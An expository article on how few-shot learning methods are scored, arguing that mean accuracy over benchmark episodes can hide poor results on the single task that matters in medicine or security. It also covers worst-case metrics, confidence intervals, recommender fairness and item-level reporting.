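# Average accuracy and single-task failure in few-shot learning, with per-task evaluation in medicine and security

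## How few-shot models are tested and scored

Few-shot learning fits a machine-learning model to a new task using very few labelled examples, building on earlier training on other data. It suits people who cannot gather thousands of labelled examples because cases are rare or an expert must spend time labelling each one. Most of the research concerns image classification. Researchers usually rank methods by their average accuracy over hundreds or thousands of small test problems drawn at random from a benchmark dataset. Someone who wants to use a few-shot model usually has a single problem to solve, and it is unclear how well the average predicts a method's accuracy on that problem.

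Suppose a clinic wants software to tell apart five skin conditions that look alike: monkeypox, chickenpox, measles, cowpox, and hand, foot and mouth disease. Its doctors have five confirmed photographs of each, 25 in all. A neural network trained from scratch on these photographs would probably memorise them and fail on the next patient. The clinic therefore starts with a network already trained on a large collection of other pictures, and uses its own photographs only to fit that network to the five conditions. In *Few-Shot Learning Pipeline for Monkeypox Skin Disease Classification Using CNN Feature Extractors*, Rashid, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested few-shot classifiers on three sets of skin photographs, one of which has 755 images of these five conditions and of healthy skin.

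### Tasks, support sets and episodes

A task is one classification problem with its own classes and data. The clinic's task is to tell its five conditions apart, and its 25 labelled photographs are the support set, the few examples from which the model learns the task. A task with N classes and K labelled examples of each is called "N-way K-shot", so the clinic has a 5-way 5-shot task. Random guessing gets one answer in N right, here 20%, and this is the baseline for judging any accuracy figure.

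Testing the fitted model requires labelled examples from the same task that were not used to fit it. On a benchmark, these examples form the query set, which is used only for scoring. An episode consists of a sampled task, a sampled support set and a sampled query set.

The episode goes back to Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), who argued in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* that a network should be trained under the conditions in which it will be tested. They trained theirs on a series of small problems, each with a few classes and a few examples per class, and then tested it in the same format on classes it had not seen. They also built miniImageNet, which has 100 classes with 600 small colour images each and is still a standard benchmark. Later work mostly splits it into 64 classes for training, 16 for tuning and 20 for testing. For a 5-way 5-shot test episode, a program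 picks five of the 20 test classes, then picks five support images and about 15 query images from each.

This procedure chooses both the classes and the support images at random. Twenty classes yield 15,504 different sets of five, and each set is a different task. Within one class of 600 images, there are more than 600 billion ways to pick five support images. A random choice of support set for a fixed task is called a support draw. Each new draw gives a new fitted model, which may be better or worse than the last.

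A new draw of support examples is easy to mistake for a new task. Rashid and colleagues say they repeated each setting over 100 randomly sampled tasks, but their 6-way test uses a dataset with exactly six classes, so all 100 episodes are the same task with different photographs.

### Ways of adapting a model

Most few-shot methods rely on a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar numbers. The simplest way to use embeddings is to represent each class by a prototype, the average of the embeddings of its support examples. In *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) assign a new image to the class with the nearest prototype. The clinic would compute five prototypes from five embeddings each, with no further training. Rashid and colleagues also use this method, with the embedding network frozen.

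*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduces MAML, which adjusts the network itself. MAML finds starting weights θ from which the network can learn a new task in one or a few small corrections. One correction is θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ), where L is the error on the support set, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and α is the step size. The earlier training phase, called meta-learning or learning to learn, applies such corrections on many practice tasks, measures the remaining error on further examples of each task, and shifts θ to reduce it.

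A simpler method is to freeze the pretrained network and use the support set to train only a new classifier on top of its embeddings. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, found that a version of this baseline performed about as well as the best meta-learning methods of the time. *Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark* (2021) reported that very large pretrained networks, fine-tuned on each task, beat meta-learners on average, even on a benchmark built for meta-learning. Woerner, Oh and Baumgartner (2026), in *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning*, acknowledge that simple classifiers on large pretrained models often do better, but report that their meta-learned network, TAIL, outscores such a classifier on most of their image datasets.

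Prompt learning applies to vision-language models, which embed images and text in a common space and can therefore classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". In *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) replace the hand-written words around the class name with adjustable vectors and fit these to the support set, leaving the image and text networks unchanged.

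With a multimodal language model, the user can put the labelled examples in the prompt, followed by the new image, without changing any weights. Off-the-shelf models have done rather poorly on images when used this way. Wang, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Decompose, Compare, and Decide*, got much better results by showing the model one support image at a time alongside the new image, asking whether the two belong to the same class, and choosing the class with the highest average score for "Yes".

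### Two levels of sampling, two accuracies

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Shimabucoro, Hospedales and Gouk, 2023) describes the two-level statistical model that all these tests share. The upper level is a distribution over tasks, which the paper calls the environment. Each task drawn from it has its own distribution of examples, from which the support and query images come. In miniImageNet, the environment is the random choice of five test classes, and the lower level is the stock of images in those classes. For the clinic, the lower level is the stream of future patients with one of the five conditions. The upper level has no clear counterpart there, because nobody drew the clinic's task from a distribution.

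Let hᵢ be the model that a method fits to the support set of episode i, and let the query set hold m images x₁ to xₘ with true labels y₁ to yₘ. The accuracy in that episode is

aᵢ = (1/m) · Σⱼ 1[hᵢ(xⱼ) = yⱼ]

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, and the sum runs over the m query images. The score of the method over t episodes is the mean of these accuracies:

A = (1/t) · (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₜ)

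A toy benchmark with three 5-way 5-shot episodes and 50 query images in each might come out like this:

| Episode | Task | Correct answers out of 50 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five kinds of vehicle | 46 | 92% |
| 2 | Five kinds of fruit | 44 | 88% |
| 3 | Five skin conditions | 21 | 42% |

The mean is (0.92 + 0.88 + 0.42) / 3 = 0.74. A paper would report 74%, which correctly summarizes the method on this benchmark. But the accuracy of each of the three fitted models is at least 14 points away from that mean, and the clinic would be using the third, which is 42% accurate.

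Mean accuracy depends as much on the dataset as on the method, so a high mean on one dataset may not carry over to another. Woerner and colleagues tested TAIL on 1,000 episodes from each of a range of datasets. In the tests with five classes and five examples per class, TAIL averaged 99.63% on miniImageNet but 23.68% on chest X-rays, where random guessing would score 20%. The best rival method reached only 25.10% on the X-rays.

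The precision of each aᵢ depends on m. With 50 query images, one more correct answer raises aᵢ by two percentage points. Wang and colleagues use one query image per episode, so each aᵢ is either 0 or 1. The mean over their 1,000 episodes is still a sound estimate of the method's average accuracy, and they checked that it stabilizes well before the last episode. But one query image is too few to estimate the accuracy on any individual task.

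### Aggregated and task-level evaluation

Shimabucoro and colleagues named two kinds of evaluation. Aggregated evaluation scores a learning method by its mean accuracy over many episodes, which is A above. Task-level evaluation estimates aᵢ, how well the model fitted to task i will do on that task, where i is the only task that matters to the user.

The notation of Woerner and colleagues helps distinguish aggregated evaluation from task-level evaluation. They treat a learning algorithm as a rule that takes in a support set and returns a fitted model. Aggregated evaluation estimates the rule's expected loss when both the task and the support set are random. Task-level evaluation assesses one model returned by the rule, with the task and the support set fixed. A rule that performs well on average can still return a poor model if the task is difficult or the support set is an unlucky draw.

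Researchers who invent a learning method want to know whether it generally beats existing ones. A single task is too noisy to show this, and it is too easy to choose one that favors the new method. *Adaptive Hebbian Memory Routing in Vision Transformers for Few-Shot Learning* (Mujawar and Golilarz, 2026), for instance, compares two versions of a network on handwritten characters and reports accuracies of 96.74% and 96.94%. That gap is too small to show up in one episode with 50 query images, so the comparison requires many episodes. A clinic, however, needs to vet one fitted model before anyone acts on its output, and Shimabucoro and colleagues name medicine and security as fields that need this kind of evaluation.

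Few-shot benchmarks test models on labelled images that a clinic would not have. The query set, used for testing, is typically several times larger than the support set, used for training. Chen and colleagues train each model on 25 labelled images in their 5-shot tests and five in their 1-shot tests, and test it on 80 more in both cases. A clinic with 105 labelled photographs, 21 per condition, would want to train on most of them. Accuracy on a large query set is therefore called oracle accuracy. It is available on benchmarks, where labels are plentiful and the experimenter pretends they are scarce. A real few-shot user has to fit and evaluate the model with the same few images, and the usual ways of doing this were unreliable when Shimabucoro and colleagues tested them.

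The relative sizes of the support and query sets vary. *Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) presents a benchmark built from ten datasets, in which the number of classes and examples changes from episode to episode. It caps the query set at 10 images per class and allows up to 500 images in the support set, so the support set can be the larger of the two. In the 6-way 10-shot test of Rashid and colleagues, the model learns from 60 photographs and is tested on 50. Even then, the user of a real system would not have 50 extra labelled photographs to check its answers against.

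Studies of prompt learning usually report a score for each dataset, which comes somewhat closer to answering the clinic's question. Zhou and colleagues fit a model to each of 11 datasets, score it on that dataset's full test set and average three runs. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prompt-Anchored Residual Adaptation for Biomedical Vision-Language Models* that biomedical studies in this line also repeat each dataset with three support sets. A reader can look up the task most like their own, but the score is still an average over several fitted models, and the clinic will have only one.

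Elsewhere, averaging over episodes is as standard as it was a decade ago. In 2017, Snell and colleagues reported mean accuracy over 600 test episodes on miniImageNet with a 95% confidence interval, which shows how precisely the mean is estimated, not how much accuracy varies between episodes. Nine years later, Woerner and colleagues report a mean over 1,000 episodes on the same benchmark, also with a 95% interval. Mujawar and Golilarz report all their accuracies as means over episodes.

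Few-shot scores have changed much more than the way they are calculated. On 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet, Snell and colleagues reached 68.20%, while TAIL reached 99.63%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because TAIL builds on a much larger pretrained network and its training data include ImageNet, the source of miniImageNet. Wang and colleagues found that most of the multimodal models they tested were already near-perfect on the standard benchmarks without any support images, and often did worse when given one per class. To test whether the models could learn from examples, the researchers had to add less familiar material, such as Egyptian hieroglyphs and Lego bricks, and run tests in which labels like "Class 1" replaced the class names. A high mean on the older benchmarks may therefore depend very little on the support set.

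## When an average is the right measure and when it is not

The mean over episodes is the right score for some uses of few-shot learning. Shimabucoro and colleagues give the examples of personalised content tagging and recommender systems, which choose films, songs or posts for each user. Each episode corresponds to one user. The support set might be a handful of that user's past ratings, and the fitted model makes suggestions only to that user. A company that runs a great many such models does well if most of them work. If a few work badly, a few users see dull suggestions, which the researchers consider acceptable.

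Shimabucoro and colleagues argue that in medicine and security, an episode may be one disease or one threat, and the model has to detect whether it is present. A model that does poorly on that episode misdiagnoses the same disease in patient after patient, or misses the same kind of attack for as long as the model is in use. Good results on other diseases do not help those patients. They call such an outcome a catastrophic failure and conclude that aggregated evaluation does not suit these fields.

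The paper makes this argument in a single paragraph and does not test it. Its argument about medicine is convincing for a clinic with one task, but less so for a hospital with hundreds. Its argument about recommender systems depends on what happens to users the systems serve badly, a question other researchers have studied.

### What a mean takes for granted

Suppose task i brings nᵢ cases and each error on it costs cᵢ. Let aᵢ now stand for the model's true accuracy on the task, rather than its score on a query set. The expected loss over all tasks is

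L = Σᵢ nᵢ · cᵢ · (1 − aᵢ)

If all t tasks have the same number of cases n and the same cost per error c, this simplifies to

L = t · n · c · (1 − A)

where A is the mean accuracy. The method with the higher mean then always causes the smaller total loss, however its errors are spread over the tasks. Someone who relies on this result needs many tasks, losses that add up across them, small individual losses, and no loss that crosses a threshold of serious harm.

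Average accuracy is a better guide for someone with many tasks than for someone with one. Suppose accuracy varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Over 400 independent tasks, the standard deviation of the mean is 10/√400, or half a point, so a company with 400 users, each with a separate task, will get very close to the benchmark average if those tasks resemble the benchmark's. A clinic with one task could easily end up 10 points below it.

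An average is a suitable measure for a streaming company, because one subscriber's fee can make up for another's cancellation. It is less suitable in medicine, because recognising one patient's eczema does not make missing another's melanoma any less serious. It is also less suitable in security, where an attacker may choose the one threat that the detector misses.

The harm from each error also matters, since a missed infection can kill and a bad film recommendation only wastes an evening. If the harm per error, cᵢ, differs between tasks but can still be summed, a mean that weights each task by nᵢ · cᵢ accounts for the difference. Benchmark averages give every episode the same weight, so a rare, harmless rash counts as much as a common, deadly cancer.

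No weighted average is the right measure when harm rises sharply below some threshold of accuracy. If a screening test is worth using only above 80% accuracy, a fall from 81% to 79% matters far more than a fall from 95% to 93%. The hospital needs to know how many of its tasks fall below 80%, and which ones.

### Ten diseases and 1,400 errors

Suppose a hospital can choose between two few-shot methods for recognising ten diseases. Each disease is a separate two-class task with 1,000 cases, and half of the cases have the disease.

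| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on each of diseases 1 to 9 | 86% | 90% |
| Accuracy on disease 10 | 86% | 50% |
| Mean accuracy | 86% | 86% |
| Errors on diseases 1 to 9 together | 1,260 | 900 |
| Errors on disease 10 | 140 | 500 |
| Total errors | 1,400 | 1,400 |

The hospital may have no reason to care which diseases the errors fall on. If all errors are equally bad, 500 errors on one disease are no worse than 500 spread over ten. A person who is equally likely to need any of the ten tests has a 14% chance of a wrong result under either method, and Method B is better for nine of the ten diseases, giving 40 fewer people a wrong result on each.

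One reply is that method B gives no benefit to people tested for disease 10. Tossing a coin would get 500 of the 1,000 cases right. Method A gets 360 more cases right than the coin on every disease, while method B gets 400 more on nine diseases and none on the tenth. Both methods gain 3,600 cases in total, so the objector can still say that they are equally good. But the hospital could match method B's accuracy on disease 10 by tossing a coin, and method B does harm if doctors trust it and skip a better test. The 50% may also come from a model that answers "absent" every time, a systematic failure that would send all 500 people with the disease home undiagnosed.

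When the same people face the same model repeatedly, two methods with the same mean accuracy can differ in how many people they fail every time. Suppose every patient is examined three times, with a fresh photograph each time, and errors on the three photographs are independent. Under method A, the chance of three wrong answers is 0.14³, or about 0.27%, which comes to 27 of the 10,000 patients. Under method B, it is 0.1³ for the first nine diseases and 0.5³ for the tenth, which comes to 9 patients and 125 patients, or 134 in all, almost five times as many as under method A. In practice, the errors are probably not fully independent, since whatever causes an error on one photograph of a patient will often cause an error on the next.

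Concentrated failure can also go unnoticed, because a hospital that tracks only its overall error rate will see 14% with either method. If it breaks the errors down by disease, method B's failure is much easier to spot than any problem with method A. It is also easier to fix, since the hospital can stop using the software for disease 10 and send those patients to a specialist. Method B then makes 900 errors on the other nine diseases, and the total stays below 1,400 as long as the specialist gets fewer than 500 of the 1,000 remaining cases wrong. So method B is probably the better choice if the hospital knows the accuracy on each disease, but the more dangerous one if it knows only the mean.

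An average can also hide unfairness. Disease 10, for example, might mostly affect one sex or one ethnic group. Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023), in *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation*, consider recommender and search systems that serve some people poorly. They regard the social effects as very different when poor service falls on people at random than when it falls mostly on people whom such technology already serves badly. The hospital's 1,400 errors could follow either pattern, and mean accuracy would still be 86%.

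An even spread is not always better. If doctors find a test useful only above 80% accuracy, they get ten useful tests from method A and nine from method B. If they need 88%, they get none from method A but still get nine from method B.

### The case against worst-case rules

A hospital choosing one method for hundreds of tasks has good reason to look at the mean. Suppose it has 300 tasks with 100 cases each. Method C averages 90% accuracy and gets 60% on its worst task, while method D averages 80% and gets 70% on its worst. Method C makes 3,000 errors in total and method D makes 6,000. A strict worst-case rule, which ranks methods by their lowest accuracy on any task, would choose method D, and the hospital would then have 3,000 more errors overall in exchange for 10 fewer on the worst task.

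The philosopher Johanna Thoma describes a related conflict, which she calls the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent can act for an individual user or for the designers and regulators who decide for many users at once, and she argues that these two perspectives call for different attitudes to risk. A user facing a single grave choice may reasonably take the safer option even if its expected result is somewhat worse. But designers and regulators who settle hundreds of independent choices at once can rely on the average, and too much caution in each choice will almost certainly make the total worse.

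This reasoning applies to the hospital with 300 tasks, but not to the clinic with one task, even if the clinic has thousands of patients. How well a model fits a task depends partly on chance, and chance evens out only over independent fits. The hospital fits a model to each new task, while the clinic fits one model and uses it for every patient, so seeing more patients will not make up for a bad fit.

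Worst-case rules also become harder to satisfy as a method spreads. Suppose each new task has a 1% chance of getting a model below 60% accuracy, independently of the others. A hospital with ten tasks then has about a 10% chance of at least one such model. With 300 tasks, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A regulator who banned any method with even one such failure would ban nearly every widely used method, including those that do much more good than harm.

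Few people accept such a strict standard elsewhere. In *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, Burri (2022) observes that people often expose innocent others to a risk of serious harm for trivial benefits. For example, people drive to the shops for ice cream, which would be impermissible if any possibility of killing someone ruled out an action.

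A more sensible rule is to set a minimum accuracy for each task, withhold the software from tasks that fall short, and use the mean to choose among the methods that remain useful. Other scores lie between the mean and the worst case. Ekstrand and colleagues mention one from search research that gives extra weight to queries on which a new system does worse than the old one. A minimum helps only if the hospital can estimate accuracy for each task, which is hard with a few labelled examples per task. That difficulty is a reason to work on better estimates, and it does not make the mean more informative about disease 10.

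### Whether poor service to recommender users is acceptable

Shimabucoro and colleagues say that a recommender system succeeds if it is accurate for most users. A high mean does not guarantee this, because a minority of very well served users can raise it. For example, Ekstrand and colleagues tested film recommenders on 1,500 users, hid five of each user's ratings, and scored each system on how near the top of its list it placed the hidden films. The best system had a mean score of 0.061 but a median of 0.021, so the typical user did about a third as well as the mean suggests. For the worst-off tenth of users, the score rounded to zero.

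They then considered whether a company should replace an older algorithm, whose mean score was 0.057, with the new one. The new algorithm gave about 30% of users worse recommendations than before. For the median user, the two scores were almost identical. Most of the gain in the mean came from women, whom the older algorithm had served worse than men. The new one closed that gap without making men worse off on average. When the researchers repeated the experiment 50 times, the gap closed consistently, but the gain in the mean was not stable. A company that looked only at the mean and its statistical significance might have rejected a change that helped the users who most needed it.

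These offline scores exaggerate how badly some people fare, because a user may enjoy a recommended film that they never rated, and the test doesn't count it as a success. Still, Ekstrand and colleagues make a good case for reporting the median, the percentiles and the distribution of changes. They would also keep the mean as one of several summaries, so that readers can compare new results with old ones.

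Other studies have found that poor service follows a pattern. In *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain*, Kowald (2025) studied 3,000 users from each of three services, for music, film and anime. He divided them into three equal groups by how much they liked popular items, then tested two common algorithms. In all six comparisons, the group least interested in popular items got the least accurate predictions. The differences were statistically significant but often small. For films, which users rate from 1 to 5, one algorithm's predictions were off by an average of 0.80 points for this group and 0.72 for the group that liked popular films most. Hardly anyone would notice a difference of 0.08 points, so "acceptable" seems fair here.

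Comparing group averages can still hide large differences within a group. Kowald's earlier *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) examined music listeners with tastes outside the mainstream, who as a group got worse recommendations than mainstream listeners. One subgroup, however, got more accurate recommendations than mainstream listeners did, while another got the least accurate of all.

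Some of this inequality is hard to avoid, because a system learns less about people who leave little data or resemble few other users. *Causal Distillation for Alleviating Performance Heterogeneity in Recommender Systems* (2024) suggests a way to separate this from the inequality that a shared model adds. It measures how much performance varies between user groups when one model serves all of them, then measures again with a separate model trained for each group. The variation that remains with separate models is the natural difference between the groups, and the rest comes from sharing a model. There are also theoretical reasons to expect a shared model to add inequality. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about preferences and how much error the system tolerates, majority users all get one of their favourite popular items, while minority users get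 a popular item even though they prefer other items.

Even a company that cares only about revenue may have reason to check how well its system works for the users it serves worst. *A Counterfactual Approach for Addressing Individual User Unfairness in Collaborative Recommender System* (2026) warns that badly served users eventually lose interest and leave. Studies differ in whether they examine results for individual users. *Single-Branch Network Architectures to Close the Modality Gap in Multimodal Recommendation* (2025) defines its accuracy measures for each user but reports only averages over all users, while *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) devotes a chapter to measuring disparities between individual users.

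Recommendations can be harmful as well as less useful, and the comparison with medicine is closer when they do harm. Reuters' *Exclusive-Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (October 2025) described an internal study in which Meta, Instagram's owner, surveyed 1,149 teenagers and then sampled what they saw on Instagram over three months. According to the full text of the story in Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, 223 of the teenagers often felt bad about their bodies after using the app. Posts that the researchers classed as close to eating-disorder content made up 10.5% of what this group saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. If everyone in the study saw the same number of posts, the overall share was about 4.7%, less than half the vulnerable group's share.

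Meta's researchers noted that teenagers who already felt bad might have sought out such posts, so the study does not show that Instagram made anyone feel worse. It still shows that a measure of accuracy may have little to do with harm. If a teenager lingers on these posts, a system that predicts what she will look at is accurate when it shows her more of them. Her episode would get a high score, and neither the mean nor a breakdown by user would reveal a problem. Meta's existing screening tools, built to catch violations of its rules, missed 98.5% of the material that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. A company spokesperson said the research was proof of its commitment to safer products.

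Researchers who work on such harms accept that they may have to give up some accuracy. *First, do no harm* (2026), on recommendations that may draw people towards suicide, measures how much worse its algorithm ranks items, judged against users' own ratings. This test makes sense only if harm to a few people can outweigh a small loss of accuracy for everyone.

The original contrast therefore holds for films and music, although "most users" calls for a median or a share of satisfied users rather than a mean. It does not hold for recommender systems in general, because whether a poor result for a few users is acceptable depends on what happens to them. In this respect, a feed of posts for teenagers may be closer to a diagnosis than to a list of films. These studies did not test few-shot recommenders, whose errors may be distributed differently.

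### Calls to report results in more detail

Concern about averages extends beyond few-shot learning. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) argues that overall scores make it hard to predict how a system will do in a particular situation. It cites work by Buolamwini and Gebru on a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but was wrong about 34.5% of darker-skinned women and only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The paper points out that the same system would have had much higher accuracy on a test containing only light-skinned faces.

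They make a similar point about averages over tasks. BIG-bench, a test of language models with more than 200 tasks, gives understanding sports and reasoning about causes equal weight in its overall score. Researchers seldom explain such choices. A system with a better average can also have strange gaps. In one study of breast cancer screening, an AI system did better overall than six radiologists, yet it missed several cancers that all six had found. Burnell later applied the argument to the well-known claim that ChatGPT scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam. He told VentureBeat, in *Rethinking AI benchmarks*, that such a score is not enough to decide whether to trust the system with legal work, because it does not show which tasks the system failed.

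Readers usually cannot break down a paper's results themselves. Burnell and colleagues cite Gundersen and Kjensmo's finding that only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences fully reported their results. They therefore recommend that researchers break down performance by any feature likely to affect it, design and label benchmarks so that others can do the same, and publish the result for every test case along with information about the case. They acknowledge that labelling takes work and that small subgroups produce chance findings. They say that how much detail is worthwhile depends on how bad a failure would be, a position close to that of Shimabucoro and colleagues.

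Others have since tried to put the idea into practice. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to over 160,000 test questions. One analysis covers a test of simple deduction, with questions such as which animal Emily the wolf is afraid of. The questions fell into three clusters that largely matched the correct answers, with "wolf" in one, "sheep" in another, and "mouse" and "cat" in the last. Part of the difference between models therefore seems to come from which animals they tend to name rather than how well they reason, and readers can't see this from the total score.

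The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a newsletter whose contributors include several of Burnell's co-authors, complained that OpenEval repeated an older proposal without credit. It also reported that a group called Evals-Consensus had published shared guidance on running evaluations and reporting results. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a common file format for test results, in which individual responses are optional.

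The two main objections to publishing results for every question are that developers might train on the published questions and that preparing the data takes time. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that researchers can delay publication or restrict access, and that they already have the responses after running the test. Both objections are weaker for few-shot benchmarks such as miniImageNet, whose images are already public. A researcher who runs 1,000 episodes already has the 1,000 accuracies, and could publish them in a small file with the classes and support images of each episode. A clinic could then look up the episodes most like its own task, and a hospital with many tasks could weight the episodes by its own patient numbers and the consequences of errors.

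## What a published average says about a single task

Few-shot papers rarely report the accuracy of every episode. Most give a mean and a ± figure, and a reader with one task must judge from those two numbers how far a single result could fall below the mean. For example, *Free Lunch for Few-shot Learning* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2021) reports a mean accuracy of 68.57 ± 0.55 on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet. Its method, LR-DC, uses similar classes with many images to guess what further examples of a new class would look like, then trains a simple classifier on the embeddings of the real and invented examples.

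### What the ± figure measures

The ± figure is half the width of a 95% confidence interval for the method's mean accuracy. Here the interval runs from 68.02% to 69.12%, which is not a range for accuracy on the next episode. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times with new episodes, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true mean.

The spread of single episodes is a different quantity. Let s be the standard deviation of accuracy across episodes, which measures how far they typically lie from the mean. The mean of n independent episodes has a standard deviation of s/√n, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 of these in each direction. Its half-width h is therefore

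h = 1.96 · s / √n

and a reader who knows h and n can recover the spread:

s = h · √n / 1.96

Running more episodes shrinks the ± figure, h, but not the standard deviation, s. *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition* (Fu, Cao and Wu, 2022) reports a standard deviation of 10.28 percentage points from its own run of LR-DC. That gives a ± figure of 0.90 with 500 episodes and 0.20 with 10,000. In both cases, if accuracies are normally distributed, 95% of episodes fall between about 48% and 89%, and only about 4% fall within the published interval of 68.57 ± 0.55.

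A narrow interval may reflect a large number of episodes rather than a method whose accuracy varies little from task to task. Fu and colleagues compare two older methods, MixtFSL (±0.79) and CGCS (±0.20). The CGCS interval is about a quarter as wide, although its standard deviation is slightly larger, at 10.20 points against 9.87. It is narrower because it rests on about 10,000 episodes, while the MixtFSL interval rests on about 600.

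The conversion works only if n, the number of tasks, is right. Yang and colleagues say they averaged over 10,000 tasks, in which case ±0.55 would imply a standard deviation of 28 points, nearly three times what Fu and colleagues measured. Another of their scores, 90.26 ± 0.98 on photographs of birds, would imply a standard deviation of 50 points, which is impossible because accuracies between 0% and 100% with a mean of 90% cannot have a standard deviation above about 30 points. Either those intervals were calculated from fewer tasks, or the ± figure is not the kind of interval the conversion assumes.

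*DVLA-RL++* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer score of 83.41 ± 0.34 on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet over 2,000 episodes. The same conversion gives a spread of 7.8 points. The mean is about 15 points higher than that of LR-DC, and the spread is about a quarter smaller. If the scores follow a normal curve, one episode in 20 would still score below 71%.

Rashid and colleagues, who tested few-shot classifiers on skin photographs, write that their mean and interval capture "variability across episodes", but the interval describes uncertainty in the mean. Because they ran 100 episodes, a reader has to multiply their ± figures by about five to get the standard deviation across episodes. Wang and colleagues plot accuracy with shaded bands of one standard error, s/√n, on either side. Those bands also describe uncertainty in the mean, and they are about half as wide as a 95% interval.

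Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, criticize studies of pretrained models for often averaging only about three draws of training examples and reporting no error bars. They fitted one such model, DINOv2-small, to the satellite photographs of the EuroSAT dataset, using one labelled image per class. Accuracy ranged from below 50% to above 80%, depending on which images they drew. They warn that with only three draws, a different random seed can change which method performs best.

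### Scoring methods by their worst episodes

Fu and colleagues argue that a real user gets one episode and cannot choose the best or the average of 500. They therefore propose ranking methods by ACC1, the accuracy on the worst episode. They also report ACC10 and ACC100, the mean accuracy on the 10 worst and 100 worst episodes. They tested every method on 500 episodes with 75 query images each, 15 per class, and averaged the results over five runs.

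The worst LR-DC episode scored 37.33%, or 28 images out of 75, where guessing would get 15. The best came close to 100%. These are some of their 5-way 1-shot results on miniImageNet, in percent:

| Method | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus three standard deviations | ACC1 | ACC10 | ACC100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixtFSL | 64.31 | 9.87 | 34.70 | 30.67 | 35.07 | 46.68 |
| S2M2_R | 64.93 | 9.18 | 37.39 | 37.58 | 42.87 | 53.40 |
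| CGCS | 67.02 | 10.20 | 36.42 | 38.70 | 44.00 | 53.50 |
| LR-DC | 68.57 | 10.28 | 37.73 | 37.33 | 42.72 | 53.54 |
| Fu and colleagues' full method | 69.59 | 9.64 | 40.67 | 40.52 | 44.94 | 55.32 |

Fu and colleagues highlight S2M2_R, whose mean is 3.64 points below that of LR-DC but whose worst episode is 0.25 points better. This reversal is weaker than it looks, because 0.25 points is much less than the 1.33 points that a single query image is worth. The means also come from the methods' original papers, while Fu and colleagues measured the worst-case scores themselves. Their worst-case figures for S2M2_R are identical to those of one of their own runs, which had a mean of 67.86%. Their own LR-DC run had a mean of 68.96%, so the gap between the means is only about one point when both come from their runs.

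Their tests of a smaller network, ResNet-18, on the same 500 episodes give a cleaner example. When they let the last group of layers adapt to the support set, instead of training only a classifier on top, mean accuracy rose from 59.53% to 60.09%. Accuracy on the worst episode fell from 30.42% to 25.60%, a drop equivalent to more than three query images. ACC100 rose slightly, so the drop was limited to a few episodes. This supports their claim that a change can raise the average while lowering the worst result.

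A model can't be trained directly on its worst episode, so Fu and colleagues use the mean minus three standard deviations as a stand-in, which they acknowledge is far from perfect. If accuracy is normally distributed, about one episode in 740 falls below this value. For any distribution, at most 10% do. In the 1-shot test, the stand-in is very close for LR-DC, at 37.73% against an actual worst of 37.33%. With five examples per class, as in the clinic, it can be far too high. It gives 59.16% for MixtFSL, whose worst episode scored 46.67%.

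Their remedy is meant to keep a handful of support images from distorting the pretrained network. They fine-tune only the classifier and the last group of layers, and penalize changes in the network's embeddings of its original training images. They then average the predictions of four models, each with the penalty computed on a different quarter of those images. Compared with their S2M2_R run, mean 1-shot accuracy rose from 67.86% to 69.59%, and worst-episode accuracy rose from 37.58% to 40.52%. In the 5-shot test, worst-episode accuracy rose from 58.66% to 63.48%.

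These are real gains, but the 1-shot spread fell only from 9.89 to 9.64 points. Accuracy rose a little in nearly all episodes, and the low-scoring ones stayed about as far behind the rest as before.

### How much of the spread is chance

Part of the spread has nothing to do with the fitted models. A model that is right 69% of the time will not get exactly 69% of 75 query images right, just as 75 tosses of a coin seldom give the expected number of heads. Landolsi and Kahl (2024), in *Tiny models from tiny data*, give a formula that separates the two parts. Let A be the mean accuracy, m the number of query images per episode, and σ the spread of the true accuracies that an unlimited query set would reveal. The observed spread s is then given by

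s² = A(1 − A)/m + (1 − 1/m)σ²

The following calculation does not appear in either paper. For LR-DC, A is 0.6857, m is 75 and s is 0.1028, which makes σ about 0.088. Chance in the query set alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5.3 points, and the true accuracies of the fitted models have a standard deviation of about 8.8 points. The squares of these two figures add up to the square of s (5.3² + 8.8² ≈ 10.3²). The true spread may be slightly larger, because picking exactly 15 query images per class removes a little of the chance variation.

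Chance also exaggerates the worst case, because the lowest-scoring episode probably had an unlucky query set as well as a poor model. If both kinds of variation are normally distributed, the model with the ACC1 of 37.33% on its 75 images would score roughly 45% on a very large query set, which is still poor.

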